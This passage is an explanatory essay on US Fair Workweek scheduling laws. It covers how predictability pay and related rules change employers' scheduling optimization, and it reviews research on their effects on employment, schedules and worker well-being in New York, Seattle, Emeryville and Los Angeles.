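Korinek and Balwit's *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, and social alignment if it pursues society's goals, taking into account everyone it affects. In their example, Mark's recommendation system increases political polarization. If this dismays him, the system has failed at direct alignment, because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he learns of it and carries on, the same system, doing the same damage, has failed at social alignment.

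The employer's reaction to the harm could distinguish these cases in scheduling too, but it is hard to interpret. Starbucks promised changes after the New York Times report, perhaps because it had never wanted such schedules, or perhaps because it wanted to end the bad publicity.

Other definitions differ on whether a scheduler that does what its owner wants is misaligned. Amodei and colleagues study accidents, in which a system produces harmful results that its designer did not intend, and this scheduler's behavior is not an accident in that sense. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a system's reward function with the welfare of all the "relevant humans," including others its behavior affects, and by that standard the scheduler is misaligned.

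Korinek and Balwit count an effect as an externality only if the people affected did not agree to it and receive no compensation from those who benefit. An employer could object that its workers agreed to variable hours when they took the job. The objection would be strong if unpredictable jobs paid more, but they don't seem to. Agreeing to variable hours is also different from agreeing to each late change, especially for someone with few other job offers.

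Calling scheduling software "misaligned" is therefore useful only when it is clear whose goals the software fails to serve. Otherwise, the word suggests a technical fault that the owner would want to fix. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that such cases call for aligning institutions as well as AI systems, because a system can carry out a company's intentions perfectly and still harm society. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly argues that success at one level does not guarantee good results at the next.

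Korinek and Balwit would call a system socially misaligned only when it goes against preferences on which society broadly agrees, so not every harm to others counts. A shop that wins customers from a rival hurts the rival, for example, but they point out that society accepts this kind of competition. Americans do not broadly agree about unpredictable hours, which most of the country still leaves to employers.

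## How do scheduling laws change the scheduler's problem?

Ten US jurisdictions have a **Fair Workweek law**, a city or state law that requires employers to give advance notice of schedules and, usually, extra pay for late changes. Employers can still aim for the lowest labor cost, but they have to commit to a schedule before they know how busy they will be, and late changes usually cost them extra.

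### Notice and pay for late changes

Most of these laws require 14 days' notice, which splits scheduling into two steps. The employer first posts a schedule, $x$, based on a forecast. Once it knows the real demand, it chooses the schedule people actually work, $a$. With the same costs as before, its problem becomes

$$\min_{x}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{a}\left(\sum_{t}\left(w\,s_t + c_u\,u_t + c_o\,o_t\right)+\pi_{add}\,A+\pi_{drop}\,R\right)\right]$$

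The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the levels of demand that the employer thinks possible. After the deadline, the employer adds $A$ shifts and removes $R$, paying the worker a premium of $\pi_{add}$ for each shift added and $\pi_{drop}$ for each one removed.

These premiums are **predictability pay**. They work as a penalty, because the employer can still make a late change if it is worth more than the premium. According to the National Women's Law Center's *Schedules Can Work* (2026), the laws move some of the cost of last-minute changes from workers to employers without prohibiting the changes. Advance notice would probably do little without the premiums, since managers at the women's clothing chain kept changing the schedules they had posted early.

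New York City sets the premiums for fast-food workers in dollars. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the rules, lists the amounts in *Fair Workweek Law in Fast Food* (2023).

| Notice before the schedule's first day | Hours added | Hours moved | Hours cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 14 days | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| Less than 7 days | $15 | $15 | $45 |
| Less than 24 hours | $15 | $15 | $75 |

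In one of DCWP's examples, a frozen-yogurt shop has a slow, rainy day. The manager asks for volunteers to go home, and Pete leaves two hours early. The shop owes him $75 even though he agreed, because the request came from his employer. If Pete earns $15 an hour, the shop saved only $30 in wages, so keeping him would have been cheaper.

Because the premiums are flat, canceling Pete's whole shift would also cost $75, so a manager who has to pay the premium anyway has a reason to cut more hours. The city counts notice back from the first day of the weekly schedule, not from the shift. If the week begins on Monday, canceling Thursday's shift costs $75 whether the worker hears on Sunday or on Thursday morning, so the premium gives the manager no reason to tell her on Sunday.

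The employer owes no premium when an emergency or dangerous weather stops it from operating, when a worker asks for the change, or when two workers trade shifts. It also owes no premium for added time that already earns overtime. But it owes the premium when a worker picks up an open shift that the employer posted in an app.

### Rest, new hires and regular hours

Most of the laws let workers refuse a clopening. This is a constraint that the worker can lift. Let $c_i$ be 1 if worker $i$ closes one night, and let $m_i$ be 1 if she opens the next morning. The rule is then

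$$c_i+m_i\le 1+y_i$$

where $y_i$ can be 1 only if she agrees, and making it 1 adds a premium to the objective. Without her consent, no saving can justify the schedule. With it, the employer compares the saving with the premium, which is $100 for a New York fast-food worker.

**Access to hours** is a priority rule that requires the employer to offer extra hours to current staff before hiring anyone new. Suppose someone quits and leaves 30 hours a week to fill. An employer that prefers many part-timers might hire two people for 15 hours each. If current staff want 18 of those hours, the rule leaves only 12 for a new hire.

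Since July 2021, New York's fast-food employers have also had to give each worker a regular weekly schedule. They can't cut those weekly hours more than 15% below the highest level of the past 12 months unless the worker agrees or they have just cause or a genuine economic reason. If a manager raises a worker's regular schedule from 24 hours to 35, it can't fall below 29.75 hours for the next year without one of these grounds. That protects the worker's income, but it might make the manager hesitate to offer the increase.

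### The ten laws compared

Schneider and Harknett list the payments under each law. New York has two rows because it treats fast food and retail differently.

| Place | Changed shift time | Canceled or shortened shift | Unused on-call shift | Clopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 1–4 hours' pay | 1–4 hours' pay | 2–4 hours' pay | No rule |
| Seattle | 1 hour's pay | Half pay for lost hours | Half pay | 1.5 times pay |
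| Oregon | 1 hour's pay | Half pay for lost hours | Half pay | 1.5 times pay |
| Emeryville | 1 hour's pay | 1–4 hours' pay | No separate payment | 1.5 times pay |
| New York, fast food | $10–15 | $20–75 | No separate payment | $100 |
| New York, retail | Banned without consent if it adds time | Banned within 72 hours | Banned | No rule |
| Philadelphia | 1 hour's pay | Half pay for lost hours | Half pay | $40 |
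| Chicago | 1 hour's pay | 1 hour's pay, or half pay within 24 hours | No separate payment | 1.25 times pay |
| Los Angeles | 1 hour's pay | Half pay for lost hours | Half pay | 1.5 times pay |
| Evanston | 1 hour's pay | 1–4 hours' pay | Up to 4 hours' pay | 1.5 times pay |
| Berkeley | 1 hour's pay | 1–4 hours' pay | No separate payment | 1.5 times pay |

The clopening payments apply when a worker's rest between shifts falls below a threshold of 9 to 11 hours, depending on the place. The New York retail row is based on the text of the law, which Schneider and Harknett summarize differently.

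Suppose an employer cancels a six-hour shift on the day it was due to be worked, and the worker earns $15 an hour. She would receive $45 in Seattle, Oregon, Philadelphia, Chicago or Los Angeles, and $75 at a New York fast-food chain. In the other four cities she would receive between $15 and $60. If the employer gave more than a day's notice, the payment in Chicago would fall to $15.

Most of the laws cover retail and food service. Los Angeles's law covers only retail, while Chicago's and Berkeley's also cover industries such as healthcare, warehousing and manufacturing. Small employers are often exempt. New York's fast-food rules apply to chains with at least 30 outlets nationwide, and its retail rules to businesses with at least 20 employees. The National Women's Law Center says that many of the laws have numerous exceptions, typically as a result of business lobbying.

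Researchers don't all count the same laws. Lambert, Henly and colleagues (2025), in *How are Municipal-Level Fair Workweek Laws Playing Out on the Ground?*, count laws in ten municipalities and one state, one more jurisdiction than Schneider and Harknett do.

The United States has no national equivalent. As of July 2026, according to Schneider and Harknett, Congress had not enacted either the Schedules that Work Act or the Part-Time Worker Bill of Rights. Some states have also barred their cities from passing scheduling laws. In a 2019 article for SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, two employment lawyers cited Georgia and Tennessee as examples. Britain's national law, the Employment Rights Act 2025, provides for guaranteed hours, reasonable notice of shifts and payment for late cancellations, but leaves many of the details to regulations.

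### Are late changes banned in New York's shops?

Accounts differ on whether New York's retail rule lets a shop make a late schedule change if it pays for it. Schneider and Harknett list predictability pay of up to $500 per instance, which suggests that it does. The SHRM article describes changes within 72 hours as "completely prohibited."

New York City's Fair Workweek Law bars retailers from scheduling on-call shifts and from cancelling a regular shift within 72 hours of its start. They also can't require someone to work with less than 72 hours' notice unless she consents in writing. According to DCWP's *Fair Workweek Law in Retail* (2022), a worker can receive $500 or her actual losses, whichever is greater, as compensation for a violation, and the city can fine the employer another $500 or more.

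Late cancellation is therefore banned, and paying the $500 does not make it legal. But "completely prohibited" is too strong for late changes in general, because employees can trade shifts, take time off or agree to extra hours, and the shop can change the schedule if a flood or power failure closes it. DCWP also ignores changes of 15 minutes or less. In New York, then, a scheduler cannot cancel a shift late at a clothing store but can do so at a burger chain for $75.

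### What half pay does to the on-call plan

In the earlier on-call example, a shift was equally likely to need four or six workers. Scheduling four and putting two on call cost the employer $450 on average, compared with $510 for the best fixed schedule. It also cost the two on-call workers $80 between them.

Seattle, Oregon, Philadelphia and Los Angeles require half pay for on-call hours that the employer doesn't use. Under that rule, each uncalled worker gets $45, half of the $90 wage. The employer's cost on a quiet shift rises from $360 to $450, while a busy shift still costs $540. The on-call plan now costs $495 on average, still $15 less than the fixed schedule.

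| Payment to each uncalled worker | Employer's average cost | Workers' average loss |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $450 | $80 |
| $45 | $495 | $35 |
| $60 | $510 | $20 |
| $80 | $530 | $0 |

Each extra dollar of payment raises the employer's average cost by a dollar, because there are two on-call workers and half the shifts are quiet. The employer is indifferent at $60 and prefers the fixed schedule above that. San Francisco and Evanston require at most four hours' pay for an unused on-call shift, which is $60 at $15 an hour.

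In this example, any payment over $60 leads the employer to give up on-call work, even though fully compensating the workers would take $80. Below $60, the employer keeps the on-call plan, and the law only moves money from the employer to the workers. The plan still costs everyone together $530, which is $20 more than the fixed schedule, but the workers bear less of that cost.

The $60 figure depends on what the employer loses when it is short of staff. If each missing worker cost $200 instead of $150, the best fixed schedule would have six workers and cost $540. The employer would then keep using on-call shifts until the payment reached $90, a full day's wage.

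Half pay also doesn't limit how many people the employer puts on call. If the employer scheduled nobody and put all six workers on call, two of them would still not be called in on a quiet shift. The employer's average cost would again be $495, but the workers would lose $195 instead of $35. All six would lose by having to stay available, including the four who are always called in, but the employer would owe half pay only for the hours that went unused.

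### A model of scheduled staff and reserves

Scheduling laws can also change how many people an employer hires. Pickens and Sojourner modeled this effect in *Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Labor Market Outcomes* (2025; published in *Industrial Relations* in 2026) and tested the model's predictions for employment in New York.

In the paper's model, an employer has $N$ workers and schedules $n$ of them for each shift. The other $N-n$ are a reserve called the bench. Shortly before the shift, the employer learns that it needs $z$ workers. If $z < n$, it sends the extra workers home. Each removal costs it $\phi_e$, because people who feel badly treated may put less effort into their other shifts. If $z > n$, it asks workers on the bench to come in, and they can refuse.

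The chance of failing to fill the gap is $g(z-n,\,N-n)$. It rises with the size of the gap and falls with the size of the bench. A failure costs the employer $\phi_s$, however many people are missing. The expected cost of a shift is

$$\phi_s\int_n^{\bar z} g(z-n,\,N-n)\,f(z)\,dz+\phi_e\int_0^n (n-z)\,f(z)\,dz$$

where $f(z)$ describes how likely each level of demand is, and $\bar z$ is the highest possible level. The first part is the expected cost of shortfalls, and the second is the expected cost of sending people home. The employer also pays for each new hire. Since a fixed share of the staff leaves in every period, a larger workforce means more hiring.

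The employer schedules workers up to the point where one more would cost as much as it saves:

$$\phi_e F(n)-\phi_s\int_n^{\bar z} g_2\,f(z)\,dz=\phi_s\int_n^{\bar z} g_1\,f(z)\,dz$$

$F(n)$ is the probability that demand is below $n$. The terms $g_1$ and $g_2$ show how the risk of a shortfall changes as the gap and the bench grow, respectively, and $g_2$ is negative. The left side represents the two drawbacks of scheduling another worker, which are a higher chance of having to send someone home and a smaller bench. The right side represents the benefit of a smaller gap.

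Equations 8 and 9 in the working paper have $\phi_e$ on the right-hand side where this one has $\phi_s$, which is almost certainly a misprint. Differentiating the expected cost gives $\phi_s$, and the appendix proofs use it too, so the mistake doesn't affect the paper's conclusions.

A premium for removing shifts replaces $\phi_e$ with a larger cost, $\pi_{drop}$, so the employer schedules fewer people and needs a larger bench in case the shift is busy. A premium for adding shifts makes calling in the bench more expensive, so the employer schedules more people at the outset and keeps fewer in reserve.

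Like the premium for adding shifts, an access-to-hours rule leads the employer to schedule more people per shift, but for a different reason. The employer must offer new hours to existing staff first, and Pickens and Sojourner assume that those staff want more hours than they get. The employer therefore hires fewer people, which leaves it with fewer workers in reserve, and it schedules more people per shift to make up for that.

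| Provision | Scheduled per shift | Total workforce | Hours per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium for removing shifts | Falls | Rises | Fall |
| Premium for adding shifts | Rises | Falls | Rise |
| Access to hours | Rises | Falls | Rise |

The on-call example shows roughly why the two premiums have opposite effects on how many workers the employer schedules. If six workers always accept an extra shift, the employer has two options. It can schedule all six and cancel two if the shift is quiet, which costs $450 plus the premium for removing a shift. Or it can schedule four and call in two if the shift is busy, which costs $450 plus the premium for adding a shift. With New York's same-day premiums of $75 for removing a shift and $15 for adding one, the first plan costs $525 and the second $465, so the employer would schedule four. If the two premiums were swapped, it would schedule six.

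If workers accepted only half of these requests, the second plan would cost $487.50. That is still less than the $510 cost of never calling anyone, but the refusals give the employer a reason to want a longer list of people to ask.

With a larger bench, workers on the posted schedule can rely more on their shifts, but the average worker gets fewer hours. People on the bench may keep their evenings free in the hope of a call. Because they can refuse, they don't count as being on call and earn nothing if no call comes. The model predicts how employers will respond to the law, but not whether workers will be better off, because it leaves out this unpaid waiting and every other effect of unpredictable hours on workers' lives.

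The model also ignores wages and treats all late changes of the same kind as equally expensive. In New York, premiums for removing shifts are larger than those for adding them, so Pickens and Sojourner expect the two premiums together to increase the workforce. Access to hours should reduce it, so the model doesn't predict whether the law as a whole will raise or lower employment.

### What happened to fast-food jobs in New York?

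To find out, Pickens and Sojourner used government records of employment in each county and industry from 2014 to 2019, a period that includes the law's start in November 2017. They compared limited-service restaurants in New York's five counties, which had about 70,600 workers in 2016, with the same industry in 175 other US counties. They also compared these restaurants with other industries in New York.

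Their method, synthetic difference-in-differences, gives more weight to comparison groups whose employment moved like New York's before the law. If fast-food jobs had been growing quickly in New York and Denver but shrinking in Detroit, Denver would get more weight because it better indicates how New York's employment would have changed without the law.

The table shows the main estimates and the ranges implied by their margins of error. The comparisons with the same industry elsewhere adjust for minimum wage changes.

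| Group | Compared with | Change in employment | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York fast food | Fast food elsewhere | +1.1% | −1.4% to +3.7% |
| New York fast food | Other New York industries | −0.1% | −8.4% to +8.1% |
| Oregon restaurants | Restaurants elsewhere | −0.8% | −4.1% to +2.5% |
| New York retail | Retail elsewhere | +0.3% | −1.7% to +2.3% |
| New York retail | Other New York industries | −3.8% | −8.6% to +0.9% |

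None of these changes is statistically significant. The first estimate is the most useful because it is fairly precise and adjusts for New York's rising fast-food minimum wage. It makes a loss of more than about 1,000 jobs unlikely. The result was similar when the researchers assumed the law's effect began earlier, either at its passage in May 2017 or when the mayor announced the plan in September 2016. The comparison with other New York industries is too imprecise to add much.

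A lack of change could mean that the provisions had large effects that canceled out, or that each had little effect. The Upjohn Institute's research summary, *Do fair workweek laws affect labor markets?* (2025), says that the incentives offset each other. Pickens and Sojourner consider that unlikely. Oregon's law has premiums for late changes but no access-to-hours rule to offset them, so any large effect of the premiums should be visible there, and Pickens and Sojourner found none. They also found no significant effect from New York's retail rules, which have neither provision.

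These checks are weaker than they look. The Oregon estimate covers three counties around Portland, and its range includes a 2.5% increase in jobs, which would be a substantial effect of the premiums. The retail rules are also a poor example of a law without penalties. A ban on late cancellation acts like an extremely high removal premium, although for only three days instead of 14. In the model, the ban should also lead employers to schedule fewer people and keep a larger bench.

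The study therefore gives good evidence that New York's law did not reduce fast-food employment by much, but little evidence about the effect of each provision. It also leaves much of the model untested, because the model predicts changes in hours per worker and in how many people employers schedule, and the public records contain no data on either.

The access-to-hours rule may have had little effect because few workers were waiting for full-time jobs. Nationally, only 2.8% of restaurant workers in 2018 and 2019 were part-time because they could find only part-time work, about half the share in the years after the 2008 recession. But many people want a few more hours without wanting a full-time job. Pickens and Sojourner cite a survey in which 40% of part-time workers wanted more hours, which suggests the rule could matter to far more people.

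Employers may also have ignored parts of the law. Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers’ and managers’ experiences with Fair Workweek laws can inform enforcement* reports that, in a study of three cities with such laws, most workers sent home early did not get the partial pay they were due.

### Does the software plan around the rules?

A premium can change a schedule only if whoever makes the schedule takes it into account. Infor sells a Fair Scheduling module that works with its forecasting and optimization software. Infor says employers can use the module to capture late changes, record why they made each change and when the worker heard about it, and pay any premium. These uses all deal with changes that have already happened, and Infor's description doesn't mention using the premiums to choose a schedule that will need fewer changes.

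If an optimizer ignores the premiums, the employer can lose money. In the example with New York's fast-food amounts, such an optimizer would still put the cost of scheduling six workers and canceling two at $450. The plan actually costs $525, $15 more than a fixed schedule of four. Before the law, the workers' loss was an externality, and leaving it out saved the employer money. The premium makes the employer bear part of that loss, so leaving it out is now a modeling error that the employer has a reason to correct. Until the employer does, workers are paid for the disruption but still have their shifts canceled.

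Adding the premiums to an optimizer is not technically difficult. Timefold's optional penalty for taking away a published shift already has the right form, and an employer could set it to match the legal amounts. A manager who knows the premiums can also avoid late changes without help from the software.

Bans are easier to add as constraints because the software only has to reject schedules that break them. Teambridge (2026), a scheduling vendor, advertises that its product stops New York retailers from creating on-call shifts, which the law bans.

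Consent is harder to represent than availability. For New York's fast-food workers, DCWP says a general statement of availability is not consent to a shift added late. The worker must agree in writing to that particular shift, and an app that collects her answer must record the date and time. An optimizer that fills a last-minute gap by assigning anyone marked available would break the law, even if the new schedule met every constraint in its model.

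## Did schedules and well-being improve under the laws?

Under the laws, more workers get two weeks' notice of their schedules and fewer work clopenings, but canceled and on-call shifts have not clearly declined. In *Fair Workweek laws in the US*, Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez (2026) drew these findings from Shift Project surveys of 87,123 hourly workers at 217 large retail and food-service companies, conducted from March 2017 to November 2023. The study covers the laws in Seattle, Oregon, Chicago and Philadelphia, and the fast-food rules in New York City.

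### The average effect of five laws

The five laws took effect at different times, which complicates a before-and-after comparison. Seattle's workers, for example, would be a poor comparison group for Chicago's 2020 law because Seattle's own law might still be changing their schedules. Schneider and colleagues therefore used stacked difference-in-differences. For each law, they separately compared the workers it covered with workers in places that never adopted one, then averaged the five results with equal weight. They also adjusted for employer, so the comparison is largely between workers at the same chain in different places.

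The table shows their estimates from the model with the most adjustments. The ranges follow from the study's standard errors.

| Outcome | Before the law | Change due to the law | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two weeks' notice | 45% | +13.0 points | +6.7 to +19.3 |
| Clopening in the past month | 45% | −8.4 points | −13.3 to −3.5 |
| Changed shift time in the past month | 65% | −6.7 points | −12.4 to −1.0 |
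| Canceled shift in the past month | 15% | −2.6 points | −6.7 to +1.5 |
| On-call shift in the past month | 24% | −1.3 points | −5.0 to +2.4 |
| Usual weekly hours | 33.6 | −0.4 hours | −1.8 to +1.0 |

Notice improved the most, but a rise of 13 points from 45% still leaves about two in five covered workers without two weeks' notice.

The last three changes are not statistically significant, but for canceled shifts this is only weak evidence that the laws had no effect. The best estimate is a fall of about a sixth, proportionally larger than the fall in changed shift times, and the range runs from a fall of nearly half to a rise of a tenth. The result for on-call shifts is more informative because it makes a fall of more than about a fifth unlikely.

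Schneider and colleagues repeated the analysis with another standard method, which compares New York's fast-food workers partly with retail workers because it uses the same comparison group for every law. The gain in notice barely changed, at 12 points. The fall in clopenings shrank to 5 points and was no longer statistically significant, and the effect on changed shift times disappeared. The gain in notice is therefore well supported, the fall in clopenings is likely, and the effect on shift times is doubtful.

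Employers don't seem to have cut compensation to offset these improvements. The researchers found no reduction in hourly wages, paid sick leave, health or dental insurance, or paid vacation.

### Why did New York improve more than Philadelphia?

Results varied widely around the average. The share of workers with two weeks' notice rose by about 25 percentage points in New York but only 5 in Philadelphia. Excluding New York, the average increase across the other four places was about 10 points. Clopenings fell by 15 points in New York and by 2 in Chicago, where changed and canceled shifts became slightly more common.

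Schneider and colleagues suggest that New York did best because it enforces its law more strongly. The city has won the largest public settlements, including $20 million from Chipotle in 2022. But the researchers had no direct measure of enforcement, and the laws also differed.

The laws differed at first in how much notice they required. New York and Seattle required 14 days from the start, but Philadelphia required only 10 days until January 2021, and Chicago until July 2022, according to Schneider and Harknett. A Chicago employer that went from three days' notice to ten would have obeyed the law in 2021, but its workers would still have reported less than two weeks' notice in the survey. Some of the weaker results may therefore reflect shorter notice requirements.

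The penalties also differed. New York's $100 payment for a clopening is the highest flat amount in the five places, and Chicago's 1.25 times pay is the lowest multiplier. That is the pattern we would expect if employers respond to the size of the penalty. Timing may also have mattered, since Chicago's law began in July 2020, early in the pandemic, and the city delayed some enforcement. With only five places, we can't separate these explanations.

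### Sleep, happiness and hardship in Seattle

An earlier study of Seattle measured well-being, which the five-law study did not. Harknett, Schneider and Irwin (2021), in *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, surveyed 754 covered workers before the law took effect in 2017, 747 in its first year and 441 in its second. They compared these workers with employees of the same companies in 24 other large metropolitan areas.

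By the second year, the law had raised the share of workers with two weeks' notice by 11 percentage points. Last-minute changes without extra pay fell by 13 points. That drop includes changes that employers still made but paid for, so it doesn't measure how many changes stopped. On-call shifts fell by 7 points, clopenings by 6 and unpaid cancellations by 3, but none of these three results was significant at the 5% level. Before the law, the average worker faced 2.8 of six unpredictable scheduling practices, and the law reduced that number by 0.5.

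| Well-being in Seattle | Before the law | Change due to the law |
|---|---|---|
| Good or very good sleep | 30% | +11 points |
| Very or pretty happy | 76% | +7 points |
| At least one material hardship | 60% | −10 points |
| Psychological distress | 30% | No significant change |

In Seattle, sleep improved and hardship fell, while both stayed level in the comparison cities. Hardship included going hungry, falling behind on bills and putting off medical care. The result for happiness is less convincing because it comes partly from a decline in happiness in the comparison cities.

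Seattle's law changed schedules too little for a fall in distress to be visible, even though the Shift Project's earlier surveys had strongly linked distress to unstable schedules. In those surveys, ending on-call shifts was associated with a 15-point drop in distress among the workers who had them. If the law spared 7% of workers from on-call shifts, distress across the whole group would fall by only about one point. A survey with 441 covered workers in its final year could not reliably detect so small a change.

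By the same reasoning, the gain in sleep looks surprisingly large. In the 2016–17 survey, 35% of workers with one or two unstable practices slept well, compared with 15% of those with five or six. That is roughly 5 points per practice, so removing half a practice should raise the share who sleep well by 2 or 3 points, but Harknett and colleagues found a gain of 11. The two surveys counted slightly different practices, and comparisons between workers could understate the harm if people report their schedules inaccurately. Chance or some other improvement in Seattle may also have contributed.

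### From the effect of the law to the effect of schedules

Harknett and colleagues also used the law to estimate how much unpredictable schedules harm workers in general. The law changed schedules for a reason unrelated to any particular worker's pay or manager, so it can serve as an instrumental variable, an outside influence that helps isolate the effect of the schedules.

In its simplest form, the calculation divides one effect of the law by another:

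$$\frac{\text{improvement in sleep}}{\text{reduction in unpredictable practices}}=\frac{11\text{ points}}{0.5}=22\text{ points per practice}$$

The researchers used a more elaborate version for yes-or-no outcomes, but it relies on the same two assumptions. One is that the law had a strong effect on schedules. Otherwise, the calculation would divide by a number too close to zero to give a reliable result. A standard test supports this assumption, with an F-statistic of 17.1, above the usual threshold of about 10.

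The second assumption, called the exclusion restriction, is harder to check. It requires that the law affected well-being only by changing the six practices. If the law also helped workers in another way, such as through extra pay, the estimated benefit of better schedules would include that help too. For example, a worker who receives a premium for a clopening can use it to pay an overdue bill, even though she still works the clopening. The scale counts some unpaid changes, but this only partly addresses the problem.

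Harknett and colleagues tried to limit the problem by combining all six practices in one scale, because the law could also affect well-being through any practice they left out. They also checked whether the law had changed who worked in Seattle. Covered workers became slightly younger and newer to their jobs. The researchers expect this change to make the estimated benefits too small, because such workers tend to have lower well-being.

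The model predicts that eliminating all six practices would raise the share of workers who sleep well from 31% to 80% and cut the share with a material hardship from 64% to 19%. These predictions are much less reliable than the measured effects of the law, because the law removed only half a practice on average and the model extrapolates from that to the removal of three. The 80% figure is hard to believe because, in the earlier survey, just 35% slept well even among workers with only one or two unstable practices.

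### Was it the law or the city?

The US Department of Labor's *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, a June 2026 review that shares the study's title, rates the Seattle study's causal evidence as low. The department's research clearinghouse explains that the law operated in only one city, so its effects cannot be separated from the effects of anything else that changed there at the same time. If Seattle's rents had stabilized or its workers had gained better sick leave in 2018, workers might have slept better and faced less hardship even without the law.

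The clearinghouse rated the study "moderate" because of its design, not because it found another cause for the results. Moderate is the highest rating it gives to non-experimental studies. The clearinghouse also lists the link between schedules and happiness as not significant. That matches the instrumental-variable estimate, which was not significant (P = 0.08), rather than the 7-point gain from the simpler comparison.

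Harknett and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing Seattle with places that had considered a scheduling law but not passed one, which might resemble it politically. The results for schedules were very similar to their earlier ones. When they compared Seattle's workers with people working just outside the city limits, the improvements in schedules and well-being were smaller.

The smaller gap with the suburbs has two possible explanations. Chains may have changed their scheduling across the whole area, so the law also helped workers it didn't cover. Or conditions may have improved throughout the region for other reasons, in which case the main estimates overstate the law's effect. The Seattle data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study also had only one survey from before the law, so it can't show whether trends in Seattle already differed from those elsewhere.

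### A daily survey in Emeryville

The law in Emeryville, a small Californian city, covers large retail and food businesses but exempts smaller ones. Ananat and colleagues compared workers at covered and exempt businesses, so any change that affected the whole city should largely cancel out. The study included 96 parents of young children, about one in six of such parents in the city's hourly retail and food workforce.

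*The Effect of the Emeryville, CA Fair Workweek Ordinance* (Ananat and Gassman-Pines, 2018) uses daily text-message surveys of parents, conducted for 30 days, in three rounds: before the law, during a "soft launch" in fall 2017, and under full enforcement in spring 2018. Parents reported the hours they had worked and the hours their employer had originally scheduled.

Before the law, employees of the large businesses had a schedule change on 13.8% of days, or about once a week, compared with 10.4% of days at the small businesses, according to Equitable Growth's *New research shows Fair Workweek laws ensure workers have more predictable schedules*. The law reduced the chance of any change on a given day by 4 percentage points and the chance of a last-minute timing change by 3 percentage points. It had no significant effect on cancellations.

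Surprise shifts, which an employer adds without warning, fell from 1.5% of days to 0.3% at the large businesses. The estimated effect of the law is slightly larger, about 2 percentage points, probably because surprise shifts became more common at the small businesses. The fall of 1.2 points at the businesses the law covered is therefore the safer figure.

The parents also had less difficulty sleeping, but Schneider and Harknett's review reports no evidence of an effect on other psychological outcomes, such as mood. Parents worked fewer but longer days, so their total hours stayed about the same. That could save a parent a commute and a day of childcare, though a longer shift may be harder to fit around a nursery's opening hours.

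This design deals with the clearinghouse's main objection to the Seattle study, because both groups worked in the same city. But only 78 parents could be followed over time, so the estimates are imprecise. Large and small businesses may also have been changing in different ways, and workers without young children may respond differently to the law.

### How a monthly question can miss an improvement

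Most of the Shift Project's scheduling questions are yes-or-no. A worker reports whether her employer changed a shift in the past month, but not how many times. If her employer changed eight shifts per month before the law took effect and four per month afterward, she would answer "yes" in both surveys, and the results would not show the improvement.

The Emeryville figures show how much difference this can make. If a change happens on a share $p$ of days, and each day is independent of the others, the probability of at least one in 30 days is

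$$1-(1-p)^{30}.$$

| Change to the schedule | Share of days | Workers with at least one in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Any change, before the law | 13.8% | 99% |
| Any change, after a 4-point fall | 9.8% | 95% |
| Surprise shift, before the law | 1.5% | 36% |
| Surprise shift, after the law | 0.3% | 9% |

Schedule changes of any kind become 29% less frequent, but a monthly question shows a fall of only about 4 points. The same question captures most of the improvement in surprise shifts, which are rare. Real figures would be less extreme because some workers have many changes and others have almost none.

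The monthly question is therefore most likely to understate progress on changed shift times, which 65% of workers in the five places reported before the laws. It is a weaker explanation for the results on canceled and on-call shifts. Because these are less common, halving their frequency for every worker would have cut the share reporting them by nearly half. The question could still miss an improvement if a small group has on-call shifts every week, since those workers would still answer "yes" after their on-call shifts were halved.

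### Larger effects in Los Angeles

Los Angeles began regulating large retailers in April 2023, too late for the five-law study. Bruey, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Unpredictable and Unstable*, compared retail workers in the city with those in parts of California that had no such law, using surveys from spring 2021 to fall 2025. The share of workers with less than two weeks' notice fell by 18 percentage points, the share with on-call shifts by 22, the share with canceled shifts by 17 and the share with clopenings by 32. The share who had the timing of a shift changed stayed the same, although a monthly question is least sensitive to this outcome.

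Clopenings, on-call shifts and canceled shifts fell far more in Los Angeles than they did on average under the five laws, and the rules don't obviously explain why. Los Angeles, Seattle, Oregon and Philadelphia all require half pay for canceled hours and unused on-call shifts.

The study had only 1,478 respondents across California, so its estimates are imprecise. Los Angeles also started with less predictable schedules than the rest of the state. If the workers who answered before the law had unusually bad schedules, a return to normal would look like an effect of the law. Shift records from three retail chains suggest a smaller change, with average notice in Los Angeles up by only 6%, though that figure measures days of notice, not how many workers got two weeks. The direction of the Los Angeles results is credible, but a 32-point fall in clopenings needs confirmation from a larger sample.

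Bruey and colleagues also found that 59% of fast-food workers in Los Angeles County, whom the law doesn't cover, get less than two weeks' notice, compared with 46% of retail workers. This gap doesn't measure the law's effect, because the two industries may always have differed and some of the retail workers answered the survey before the law began.

### What the laws target and what changed

Across the four studies, the practices that improved most consistently are those an employer can fix while drawing up the schedule.

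| Target of the laws | Five laws | Seattle | Emeryville, per day | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks' notice | +13 points | +11 | Not reported | +18 |
| Clopenings | −8 | −6, not significant | Not reported | −32 |
| Changed shift times | −7 | −13, unpaid changes only | −3 | No change |
| Canceled shifts | Not significant | −3, unpaid only, not significant | Not significant | −17 |
| On-call shifts | Not significant | −7, not significant | Not reported | −22 |
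| More hours for current staff | Not significant | No effect | No change | Not reported |

A manager can post a schedule 14 days ahead and avoid giving the same person a closing shift and the next opening shift without knowing how busy the store will be. Managers use cancellations and on-call shifts to respond to demand on the day, and most of the laws only require employers to pay workers extra for them.

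In the earlier on-call example, half pay for workers who weren't called in left the on-call plan $15 cheaper than the best fixed schedule, so an employer that paid everything it owed would still have used on-call shifts. The survey result for on-call shifts could therefore mean either that workers now receive money for the disruption or that employers are ignoring the rule. Schneider and colleagues favor an explanation closer to the second, in which managers misunderstand the rules or exploit their ambiguities. But their survey outcomes only count how many workers had an on-call shift and don't show whether employers paid for those shifts.

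### How much did workers gain?

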